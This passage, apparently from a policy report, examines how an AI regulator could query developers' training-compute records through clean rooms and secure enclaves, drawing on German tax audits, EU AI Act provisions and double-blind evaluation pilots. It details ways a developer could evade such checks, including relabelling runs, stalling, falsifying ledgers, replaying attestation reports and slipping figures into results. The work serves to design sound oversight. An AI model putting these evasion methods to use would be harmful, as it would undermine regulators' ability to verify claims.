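The right to a copy probably makes the other two kinds of access work better, because a taxpayer who answers the auditor's questions evasively knows that the auditor can ask for a copy of everything instead. A regulator that could only send queries would not have this threat.

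### The duty to cooperate

German taxpayers must help with the audit at their own expense. For direct access they must show the auditor how to use the system, and for indirect access they must also provide staff who know it. On request, they must supply an overview of the system's contents, including descriptions of its tables and fields, because an auditor would otherwise find it hard to know what to ask for.

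The taxpayer first decides which data is relevant to tax, and must keep everything else out of the auditor's reach, for instance by redacting it. The tax office can use anything the taxpayer lets the auditor see by accident, and can demand any relevant data the taxpayer leaves out. The ministry gives the example of a shop that supplies only daily totals from its till although it has archived the individual sales.

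The tax office also refuses reports in which the business chose the fields and rows, because it cannot check them. This is also a problem for clean rooms, because a query's result is a selection. The objection is weaker if the regulator wrote the program that made the selection, but the regulator still needs to know that the program ran on the complete ledger.

A business that doesn't provide access can be fined up to €25,000, according to Deloitte's *Digital tax audit*. A fine that size would matter little to a large AI developer, but a second consequence might matter more. The tax office must normally presume that books that follow the rules are correct, unless there is reason to doubt them. Since the 2024 update, the GoBD rules also reflect a change to the Fiscal Code under which books lose this presumption if the business does not supply its data through a digital interface prescribed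 by law. If it had the legal power, an AI regulator could similarly accept a developer's figure for training compute only if the ledger behind it is available in the required format.

Access rights have not been enough to stop German businesses from falsifying records. A 2016 law against manipulating digital records required electronic tills to have a certified security device from 2020. A regulator would also need more than a right to query training records to detect false ones.

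### Agreeing on a format

German payroll data and till records have mandatory formats, but in June 2026 ordinary bookkeeping still had no single mandatory format, more than two decades after parliament introduced the right of access. The ministry has offered a voluntary standard for describing the data, built around the audit software that tax offices use. It was still consulting that month on a regulation to prescribe one interface for bookkeeping data.

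The DStV, an association of tax advisers, welcomed the revised draft in *BMF-Entwurf einer Buchführungsdatenschnittstellenverordnung* (2026) and argued that standard data structures could modernise audits. The federal chamber of tax advisers, the Bundessteuerberaterkammer (2026), objected that the regulation would in effect be the legal basis for a drastic penalty, presumably the loss of the presumption that the books are correct. The banks' association complained that the draft did not suit bank bookkeeping, according to *Vorschläge zur Anpassung der digitalen Schnittstelle für Buchführungsdaten in Außenprüfungen* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (lobbying register).

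Training records could be easier to standardise, because few developers train models near the regulatory thresholds. A regulator could start with columns for the job, the model, the purpose, the chip type, the accelerator-hours and the average utilisation weighted by hours. It would have to specify the units and require a single identifier for each model, so that a developer could not log run B under a code name without breaking the rules. The format would need updating as training methods change, and Sentinel's format has also been updated over time.

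With a common format, a regulator could send the same program to more than one holder. Suppose the invented developer carried out run A in its own data centre and run B at a cloud company. The developer would return 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP and the cloud company 1.764 × 10^24, and the regulator would add them to get 8.064 × 10^24. The cloud company is more like a Sentinel insurer than the developer is, because the question isn't about its own conduct, although some cloud companies have close ties to the developers they serve. The cloud company might not know the purpose of run B or which model it contributed to, so the regulator would still depend on the developer for those two columns.

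## Who may refuse a query, and who may see it

A rule about refusals has to stop developers from stalling and regulators from asking for more than they need. In the Christchurch Call pilots, Dailymotion could refuse any query. That suited a volunteer, but a company under investigation could use the same right to end the investigation. A company with no right to object would have no defence against excessive queries.

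Companies sometimes stall regulators. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the European Commission has taken the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu did not cooperate actively with an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025 and failed to comply with several requests for information and documents. That case falls under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. In AI oversight, a regulator might also overreach, for example by running a query that returns the utilisation of every training job when it needs only the total compute.

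### Four rules for refusing a query

Under an owner's veto, the developer can refuse a query for any reason or none. This fully protects it against overreach, but also lets it stall for as long as it likes. The regulator could fine developers that refuse, but a developer might choose to pay the fine if it expects an honest answer to do it more harm.

The regulator could instead let the developer object only on stated grounds and before a deadline, and run the query if no objection arrives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their developers, sets a similar procedure for disclosing information that a company claims is confidential. The company has one week to object to a planned disclosure. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least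 another week before disclosing.

If the same timetable applied to queries, a developer could delay each one by two weeks, plus the time the Commission took to write its decision. A query that went through four versions, which is plausible given the problems with mock data, could take more than eight weeks. Letting developers object only to the changed lines in later versions would save much of that time. The Commission would also need people to write the decisions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter on verification. The report found that the AI Office's planned staffing and budget appeared inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

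This rule protects less well against overreach, because the Commission would be ruling on objections to its own queries. A court could review the decision later, but it could not undo the disclosure of a secret to the regulator.

A neutral referee would remove that conflict of interest. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses a related precedent, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*. In that 2025 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on trade secrecy to withhold an explanation of an automated decision must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see. For queries, the referee would have to be independent of both the regulator and the developer. It would also need its own deadline, so that a developer could not stall a query indefinitely during the review.

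A qualified referee could be hard to find, since many people who can read a utilisation log have probably worked for a developer. The implementing regulation has tests for the independence of the Commission's outside experts, covering shared ownership, staff and contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. A referee could have to pass the same tests, though the experts act for the Commission and so are not neutral.

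If the developer has no right of refusal, every query from the regulator runs. The developer can't delay a query by filing objections, but if it operates the server, it can still stall by, for instance, loading tables late or leaving columns unexplained. The only protection against overreach would be fixed limits on what any query may return. The regulator and developer could at least argue about those limits before an investigation started, when neither knew which limits it would want.

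For enforcement, a referee who hears objections on stated grounds seems the best of these options. This would work better if the query ran right after a security check and the referee held the result while the two sides argued about releasing it. The developer could still delay the answer by stalling, but could not use the time to change the records it came from.

### Requests for information

EU law does not expressly provide for code-to-data queries, so it has no rule for refusing one. The closest powers are in several articles of the AI Act, and they differ in whether they cover training records and in who would run the program.

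Article 91 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its broadest access to facts about a general-purpose model. The Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which would include the job ledger. The developer must supply it, and the article has no exception for trade secrets.

Under Article 91, the developer finds the answer and sends it to the Commission. The Commission could ask a developer to run a particular program and return the output, since the output is information and the article's wording doesn't rule this out. The developer might reply that it only has to hand over information it already holds. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would have something like the German tax office's indirect access, but without a tax auditor's option to switch to reading the records directly.

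The Commission used Article 91 within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's date was the Saturday of the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

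Accounts also differ on how many companies received requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies in all. Mondaq gives that figure for the requests about copyright and training data alone. Virkkunen, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

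The requests were for companies' own descriptions of their practices. The Commission wants to rely less on such descriptions, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. Those are for testing models, though, and wouldn't show how much compute went into training one.

According to Mätzler, the first requests had the title "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the Act now distinguishes between a simple request, which a company may ignore, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a model developer for failing to comply with a request, or for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer can have its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for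 what they send.

The maximum fine for a false answer equals the maximum for the breach it might conceal. A developer that has already failed to notify the Commission of a large model may therefore think it has little more to lose by lying, unless it expects a separate fine for each offence.

A developer can't easily outlast the time limit for fines through delay alone. The Commission has five years from the conduct, or from its end if the conduct continues, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count towards the total.

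### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance when a written answer is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission or its experts can run their own tests, which is closer to a query. But the article gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", including its source code, and does not mention training records.

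Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation lists the kinds of access that the Commission can demand:

- access through an API, or internal access
- the source code and the model's weights, meaning its parameters
- the infrastructure used to host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it

The access may extend to every level that the developer gives its own employees, and beyond. Since some employees can presumably read the job ledger, the Commission could argue that it may read the ledger too. The stronger argument is probably that it may not, because the regulation implements Article 92 and cannot widen it, and a ledger of past jobs is not part of a model. The list also covers the infrastructure that hosts the model, not the cluster that trained it.

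Access to the weights would still help the Commission check a claim about compute. It could count the model's parameters, which are N in the formula 6 × N × D. The developer would have to supply D, the number of training tokens.

Article 2 also bars "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation is too recent for the EU's courts to have settled what this means. If the same condition applied to queries on training records, a veto would almost certainly breach it, because it could stop the evaluation altogether. An automatic scan for malicious code that took a few minutes probably would not.

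A rule that the developer's staff must read each query is harder to judge. One short review might not be a material impediment, but a review of every correction could be. The Commission's decision requesting access must set a time limit and can set minimum speed and throughput. If it set those minimums, a slow review could breach an explicit condition, and the Commission wouldn't need to prove that the delay had damaged the evaluation.

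The Commission can also require the developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer subject to this power would find it hard to insist on reading and approving each query first.

### Datasets and inspections

The European Commission's *Article 74* contains the provision that most resembles a code-to-data power. Paragraph 12 gives authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems, including remote access through an API or other technical means. An authority with remote access could plausibly run its own program on a dataset, but it could also see the data, so this isn't a clean room. The datasets also would not show how long each job ran.

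The power also has little to apply to yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, but the rules classifying systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Most systems already on the market by those dates will stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

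The same amendment created Article 75a, which lets AI Office officials inspect remotely or in person, enter business premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies and demand explanations. If the company resists, they can call on the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary.

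These powers cover some AI systems but not models. The European Commission's *Article 75* assigns the AI Office systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group, with exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The compute threshold applies to models, and the separate enforcement rules for models, in Articles 88 to 94, don't include a power to inspect premises. An inspector examining a developer's chatbot might come across the training ledger for the model it runs on. The Commission could use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include the rules on models. Planning an investigation around such a find would be risky, because the developer could argue that the ledger had nothing to do with the system under inspection.

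The difference also affects penalties for stalling. A company that refuses an inspection of its AI system can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. For model developers, Article 101 expressly creates only fines, though it mentions periodic payments when explaining how to set the amount of a penalty. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only with evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage.

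No current provision clearly lets the Commission run its own query on the training records of a general-purpose model. Article 91 covers the records, but the developer produces the answer. Article 92 lets the Commission run its own tests, but on the model rather than the records. Article 74(12) gives remote access to datasets, but only for high-risk systems. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to receive information through an API in real time and to set the method and duration. The API could carry a running total of compute, but the regulation governs how information is sent, not what the Commission may demand.

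### Confidentiality

The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, and *Article 78* also limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this sets too high a bar for regulators, because a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming that something is confidential.

The implementing regulation weakens that tactic once proceedings are open. The Commission can then set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This rule covers what the Commission may disclose from its file, but doesn't help it obtain a record.

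A query that returned one number would be easier to defend as strictly necessary than a copy of the whole ledger. But once a clean room existed, a developer could argue that no request for copies was strictly necessary. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would lose the threat of demanding a copy, the kind of threat that makes German taxpayers answer carefully.

### California and New York

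The two main US state laws on advanced AI rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed later that year, also requires safety plans and incident reports, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

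Neither law expressly lets the state run a program on a developer's training records. A state attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but the state would then hold copies.

### Should the developer see the query?

Whoever approves a query has to read it, and a developer that reads it can learn what to falsify. Suppose the invented developer's run B used 4 million accelerator-hours instead of 1.4 million, so that it performed 5.04 × 10^24 FLOP and the total for both runs was 1.134 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The compute query skips any job with the purpose "evaluation". If the developer reads that line before the query runs, it can relabel run B as an evaluation, and the query will return 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

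Even if the ledger is accurate, a query about one week in March suggests that somebody has told the regulator about that week. The developer could then look for the whistleblower, or delete related messages that the regulator has not yet requested.

EU procedure already gives model developers considerable warning. A request under Article 91 or 92 must state its purpose, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* adds that model developers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's product surveillance regulation. These normally include at least 10 working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, unless the matter is urgent. Before an inspection of an AI system, however, the AI Office must tell the national authority but need not tell the company.

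Hiding the query avoids tipping off the developer but also makes it harder for the developer to catch a leak. A hidden query could return the utilisation of each run alongside the total, either because the regulator's programmer was careless or because somebody wanted the figures, and the developer might never find out. If the regulator had also ordered the developer to turn off its logs, the developer would have no record to prove a leak later.

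One compromise is to let somebody else read the query for the developer. The implementing regulation uses this approach for evidence. Outside lawyers and technical experts engaged by the accused company can see unredacted documents on the Commission's file. They may not share the contents with the company, and must report it if they join the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. Such experts could check a query for leaks without revealing it to their client. They might not know which figures the client considers sensitive, so the developer would have to give them a list in advance. The developer would also be paying them, so a regulator with a secret source might not trust them.

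Another compromise is to show the developer the code after it has run but before the result leaves the clean room. The developer could then object to a leak, but could no longer relabel run B in time to change the answer. It could still have falsified the ledger months earlier. A secure enclave could also show the developer a redacted version of the code. All these arrangements work better if the developer has to commit to a fixed version of its records before it learns what the regulator will ask, because a tip-off then helps it much less.

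### Using a result to support a fine

Before fining a model developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can see every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets redacted, but it has no right to see the file before the findings arrive. The Commission could therefore keep a query hidden during the investigation. If its findings relied on the result, it would have to disclose the query, because the developer could not contest a number without knowing how the query calculated it.

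If the records belong to the accused developer, it can check the result by running the program again. The Commission is in a weaker position because it has never seen the records. If the developer replies that half of the enlarged run B was evaluation, accepting that claim would remove 2.52 × 10^24 FLOP and leave 8.82 × 10^24, below the threshold. To answer, the Commission would need another query on the job descriptions or a copy of the relevant rows, which it could request under Article 91. In a contested case, a clean room might therefore reduce how much data leaves the developer's servers without keeping all of it there.

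The position is reversed if the result comes from a cloud company's records. The accused developer may never have seen them, and the Commission's file would contain just one figure, so even experts with access to the whole file would have nothing more to examine. Those experts could be allowed to run their own queries on the same records, but the cloud company would have to keep the records unchanged and the Commission would have to keep the exact program and library versions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, and a fine would be more likely to survive if the defence could reproduce the figure behind it.

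A query result may be easier to use against a false answer. If the developer had told the Commission that the model took 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP but its ledger gave 1.134 × 10^25, the Commission would have two conflicting figures from the developer. It would still need to show negligence or intent, and the developer would try to explain the difference. The query would show no conflict if the developer had falsified its ledger to match its answer.

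## How secure enclaves protect the query and the records while they run

In the basic PySyft arrangement, the query runs on the developer's server. Even with an accurate ledger, the developer could change the program or send back a different number, and the regulator couldn't tell. Running the query on the regulator's server would prevent this, but it would put a copy of the records there.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google, OpenMined and their partners, explains that whoever operates a computer can read everything on it and can pretend to run one program while running another. A secure enclave blocks the operator's access to its memory and reports which program is running. The operator could still cheat, but would normally need the chip's manufacturer to collude.

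### How an enclave works

Current enclaves usually protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that runs on a physical one. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. NVIDIA offers something similar for accelerators, starting with the H100. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version in detail, and the others follow the same principles.

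The protection starts with memory encryption. When the virtual machine starts, the chip generates a new key that never leaves the protected hardware and disappears when the virtual machine stops. The chip uses this key to encrypt data going to main memory and decrypt it when it returns. An operator with full control of the physical computer can read the memory but finds only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

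Encryption alone would not stop an operator from restoring an old block of encrypted memory. If the operator did this just after the compute query added run B to its total, the total would go back to 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the operator couldn't read it. SEV-SNP's hardware therefore also checks memory each time the virtual machine uses it, and raises an error if somebody has replaced, moved or restored a block.

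Next comes measurement, which establishes what software is running. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes at all. It works through the starting software one page of memory at a time, and each step includes the result of the step before:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, page contents, page address, page type, permissions)

The final fingerprint changes if somebody alters one byte or loads the pages in a different order.

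In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the fingerprint covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or network, which would probably include a regulator's query. So each layer of software has to fingerprint the next one before running it, up to and including the query.

The check can fail if the fingerprint leaves out one layer of the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of enclaves that Meta built so it could summarise WhatsApp messages without reading them. The system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load code that copied out the messages, without changing the fingerprint. A clean room with the same gap would let the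 developer swap the compute query without the regulator noticing. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 and partly addressed four. The eight it left unaddressed were minor.

### The signed report

The regulator is remote, so the enclave has to send it the fingerprint in a form that the developer can't forge. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip signs an attestation report that contains the fingerprint, the firmware versions, security settings and 64 bytes that the software inside the enclave can fill in.

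The developer could run the expected program once, save the genuine report and show it again while running something else. To prevent this, the regulator sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the enclave includes it in the 64 bytes. WhatsApp's reports originally had no nonce. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept presenting its report from a fake server indefinitely.

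The developer might also pass on a fresh report from an honest enclave while connecting the regulator to a different machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The regulator uses that key for its connection, so it knows the connection ends inside the enclave and the number it receives came from there.

All this has to fit in 64 bytes, so the usual method is to list the items in a longer document and put that document's fingerprint in the report. The list could include the query, its result and a fingerprint of the records, which would tie the result to one version of the records.

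### Knowing what the fingerprint stands for

A fingerprint is useful only if the regulator knows which software produces it. If the source code is public, the regulator can build the program itself and check whether it gets the same fingerprint. This only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that it gives exactly the same file every time. A timestamp inside the file or a library without a fixed version can change the fingerprint.

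With reproducible builds, the regulator can have someone else rebuild the program. Trask and colleagues point out that every honest rebuilder gets the same result, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. A regulator with few engineers could rely on a university or a national testing institute. If the developer's software is closed-source, however, the regulator can confirm that the program is the same one that ran last time, but not what it does.

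Each side then checks the report for itself before it releases anything. For the compute query, the developer would check that:

- the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to
- debugging features, which could let someone look inside, are off
- the firmware has the latest security fixes
- the software sends out only the approved result.

The developer would then send the ledger, the utilisation log and the chip list over the encrypted connection. The regulator would make the same checks, mainly to confirm that nobody had altered its query.

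Several regulators can check the same report. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) propose a sandbox in which an enclave records each action of an AI agent for regulators to verify, and note that the regulators don't have to trust the developer or one another. Similarly, a national authority could check a result the European Commission had obtained, without asking the developer to run the query again.

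AMD's chips can also block a virtual machine from starting unless its fingerprint matches one that an approved party signed beforehand. The regulator could then keep a list of trusted signers instead of a list of fingerprints, which would fit well with the shared code reviews that Kotevska and colleagues propose.

### Hiding part of the code

An enclave doesn't settle whether the developer should see the query, because the developer's check depends on knowing what software is inside.

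Trask and colleagues propose a way to hide some of the code. Any program can be broken down into smaller and smaller functions, until the pieces are too basic to be anyone's secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Public libraries contain these basic functions, and it is usually clear which of them can send data over a network. One side can therefore black out part of its program, as long as that part calls only functions on an agreed allow-list of harmless functions. OpenMined's syft-restrict tool checks this, and the other side receives the redacted code with an attestation that the check has passed.

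For the compute query, the developer might see something like this:

```
function query(jobs, usage, chips):
    [redacted: calls only "filter rows", "add", "multiply", "average"]
    return one number
```

The developer would know which tables the program reads and that the program can't open a network connection or write a file. The developer wouldn't see the line that skips evaluation jobs, so it would be less likely to realise that relabelling run B would change the answer. It could still guess the query's subject, because a query that reads the job ledger and the utilisation log and returns one number is probably about training compute.

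The allow-list doesn't fully protect the developer, because a query can combine harmless functions into a harmful program. For example, a query could hide run B's utilisation in the last digits of the total using only multiplication and addition. The allow-list stops data from leaving by any route except the answer, so somebody still has to check the answer.

Redaction also wouldn't work well for code the developer supplies. The developer may need a program to convert its internal logs into the regulator's format, and might want to redact parts of that program to hide how its systems work. But a conversion program that used only harmless arithmetic could still halve the hours for run B. An allow-list can show that hidden code doesn't leak secrets, but not that its results are correct, so the regulator should insist on reading any conversion code in full.

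### The 2024 pilot

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined first tried this arrangement across two organisations in 2024, to see whether an evaluator could test a model without seeing it or revealing the test questions to the model's owner. They used public substitutes for the private model and questions: GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset.

Each organisation ran its own PySyft server that held its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave was a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, both organisations reviewed and signed it, and the two servers sent their assets to the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who started the evaluation received the result. The enclave then shut down and kept nothing.

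The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. OpenMined concluded that future work should look for ways to shorten approval, since the machines were already fast enough.

That is a very good time for a first attempt, but the test was about as easy as possible because the parties wanted it to work, the code was short and nobody's secrets were at risk. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real case. Participants found the process too technical and asked for something like the padlock icon browsers show for secure websites.

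Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation reports. OpenMined notes that anyone could run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever does.

### The 2026 double-blind evaluations

The same method protected real secrets for the first time in 2026. Google DeepMind announced the tests on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private, using prompts they wanted to keep private so that no model could train on them.

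AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that works on AI auditing, went first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

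The enclave ran on Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for this kind of shared computation. It was a single virtual machine with Intel's TDX protection and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
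3. Each party requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its asset for the other to work with.
5. Each party uploads its secret asset and its code, parts of which it may redact.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, including the evidence that redacted parts use only allow-listed functions, and approves it.
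7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

In the AILuminate test, AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the model's responses, and its staff graded the responses. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and neither evaluator saw the model's weights.

### What the 2026 tests left open

Trask and colleagues admit that the evaluators could not check all of the code. The plan depended on building the model's code from open-source parts, so that redacted sections would call only public functions. Replacing all of Google's proprietary functions was too much work, so some of the code could be neither inspected nor put on an allow-list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, and the evaluators had to trust that the unchecked code didn't copy their prompts out of the enclave.

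Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the operating system that Confidential Space uses inside the enclave, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But anyone who checks a fingerprint is comparing it with one that Google supplied.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation reports confirming the enclave was genuine. The evaluators therefore had to rely on Google's honesty for part of a system designed to make that unnecessary, though this doesn't suggest that anything went wrong.

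Part of this problem already has a solution. In the version of the platform tested in *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs, could verify the platform's reports instead of Google. But Intel's service relies on a list of acceptable software that it downloads from Google, and Pey and colleagues warn that someone who corrupted the list could get altered firmware accepted. Intel also makes the chip, so using its service reduces reliance on Google but requires more trust in Intel. The assessment, which Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, found no major vulnerabilities, only minor weaknesses in how the software was configured.

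These gaps would matter more in an investigation than in an evaluation. An evaluator that dislikes the terms can decline to take part or publish its results with a caveat, but a regulator that fined a developer based on an enclave's answer would have to explain in court why part of the software was unreadable.

### From testing models to querying records

Both pilots tested models, as did a prototype by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues. The prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, runs safety benchmarks in enclaves for an auditor and a developer that don't trust each other. A query on training records would use the same hardware and would be simpler in some ways.

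For one thing, it needs much less computing. If the developer logged the utilisation of each accelerator once a minute, its 6.4 million accelerator-hours would produce 384 million readings, or about 6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. An ordinary server could hold them in memory and add them up without an accelerator.

This also avoids the main drawback of enclaves, the slowdown they cause. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. An enclave typically slows such a model by 5% to 7%, but tools for examining the model's internal workings raised the slowdown to between 33% and 38%. Most of the delay came from encrypted traffic between the processor and the accelerators, which a sum over a ledger wouldn't need. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for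 Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

The code would be easier to check too. The 2026 evaluators could not inspect all the software that runs Gemini, whereas the compute query is ten lines of arithmetic. The regulator and the developer could both read every line, or use the allow-list for any lines the regulator wanted to hide.

The closest existing system to a records query is probably the one Google uses to study how people use its AI tools, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). A user's device encrypts a record and attaches an access policy listing the programs that may process the record and the settings they must use. A separate enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to programs on the list. The policies go into a public log, and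 anyone can rebuild the software from open-source code. Google's analysts receive only totals with calibrated noise added. The system is in production, and Google designed it to handle billions of records a day.

An AI developer could similarly encrypt each month's ledger entries with a policy naming the regulator's approved programs. A query could then run months later without a new approval. This would remove many chances to stall but, as with a template, it would cover only the questions the regulator had already written down.

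Other parts would be harder than in the pilots:

- **Refusal.** Enclaves don't guarantee that a program will run. The operator can always switch the machine off, and a developer that can work out the answer from its own records may do so when it expects a bad one. The law would have to treat this as a refusal.
- **The answer.** In the double-blind tests, the evaluator was entitled to read the model's responses. A total from a ledger is derived from the developer's secrets, so the developer will want some control over what leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for results alongside the enclave.
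- **Who sees it first.** An enclave can send the answer to the regulator alone, instead of showing it to the developer first as ordinary PySyft does. The developer would then have to rely on checks inside the enclave, or on a referee, to catch a leak.

### What both sides still have to trust

An enclave replaces trust in the operator with trust in the company that made the chip. The regulator has to believe that the manufacturer put no back door in the hardware, keeps its signing keys safe and writes sound firmware, which outsiders cannot rebuild. A flaw in the firmware can break the guarantees. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys from an earlier generation of AMD chips. An attacker with that secret can forge reports. AMD has since patched the flaw that the attack started from.

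The parties can limit this risk by rejecting reports from old firmware, but they have to check the version properly. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp accepted whatever version number the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so vulnerable firmware could have passed as up to date. A cautious regulator could also run the same query in an AMD enclave and an Intel one, so that a forger would have to defeat both. This would also avoid depending on a single chip maker, which is a concern because chip makers sell to AI developers.

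An enclave's security also depends on who hosts the machine. In 2025, researchers published two attacks that extract secrets from enclaves, both of which require physical access to the computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in a guarded data centre resist such attacks better. AMD's security model assumes that the company hosting the hardware won't physically attack it. That assumption is less reasonable when the host is the company under investigation, whose staff can open the computer, than when it is a cloud company protecting its reputation.

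| Host | What the host could gain by breaking into the enclave |
|---|---|
| Developer | Read a hidden query, or forge a report with a false total |
| Regulator | Read the developer's records |
| Cloud company | Little for itself, but it might act for a developer that is a major customer |

A cloud company with no close ties to the developer therefore looks like the best host. The regulator could insist on such a host by accepting only reports signed by chips in a named data centre, since a report can identify the individual chip that signed it. Meta added controls on which processors to trust after Trail of Bits raised a similar concern. Some cloud providers use a type of AMD key that hides the chip's identity, so the regulator would have to reject reports signed with that type of key.

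Some information also leaks without a break-in. The operator can see how long a program runs, how much data goes in and out, and sometimes its memory access pattern. A developer hosting a hidden query might notice that it loaded only the files from March. The query could avoid this by always loading every table, which takes little extra computing for a few gigabytes. Cheu and colleagues concede that their system doesn't yet prevent such leaks.

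An enclave protects a program from outside interference but doesn't correct errors in the program. The query that took a plain average of the utilisation log would return the same wrong total, 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, with a valid signature.

### Which code ran, and on what

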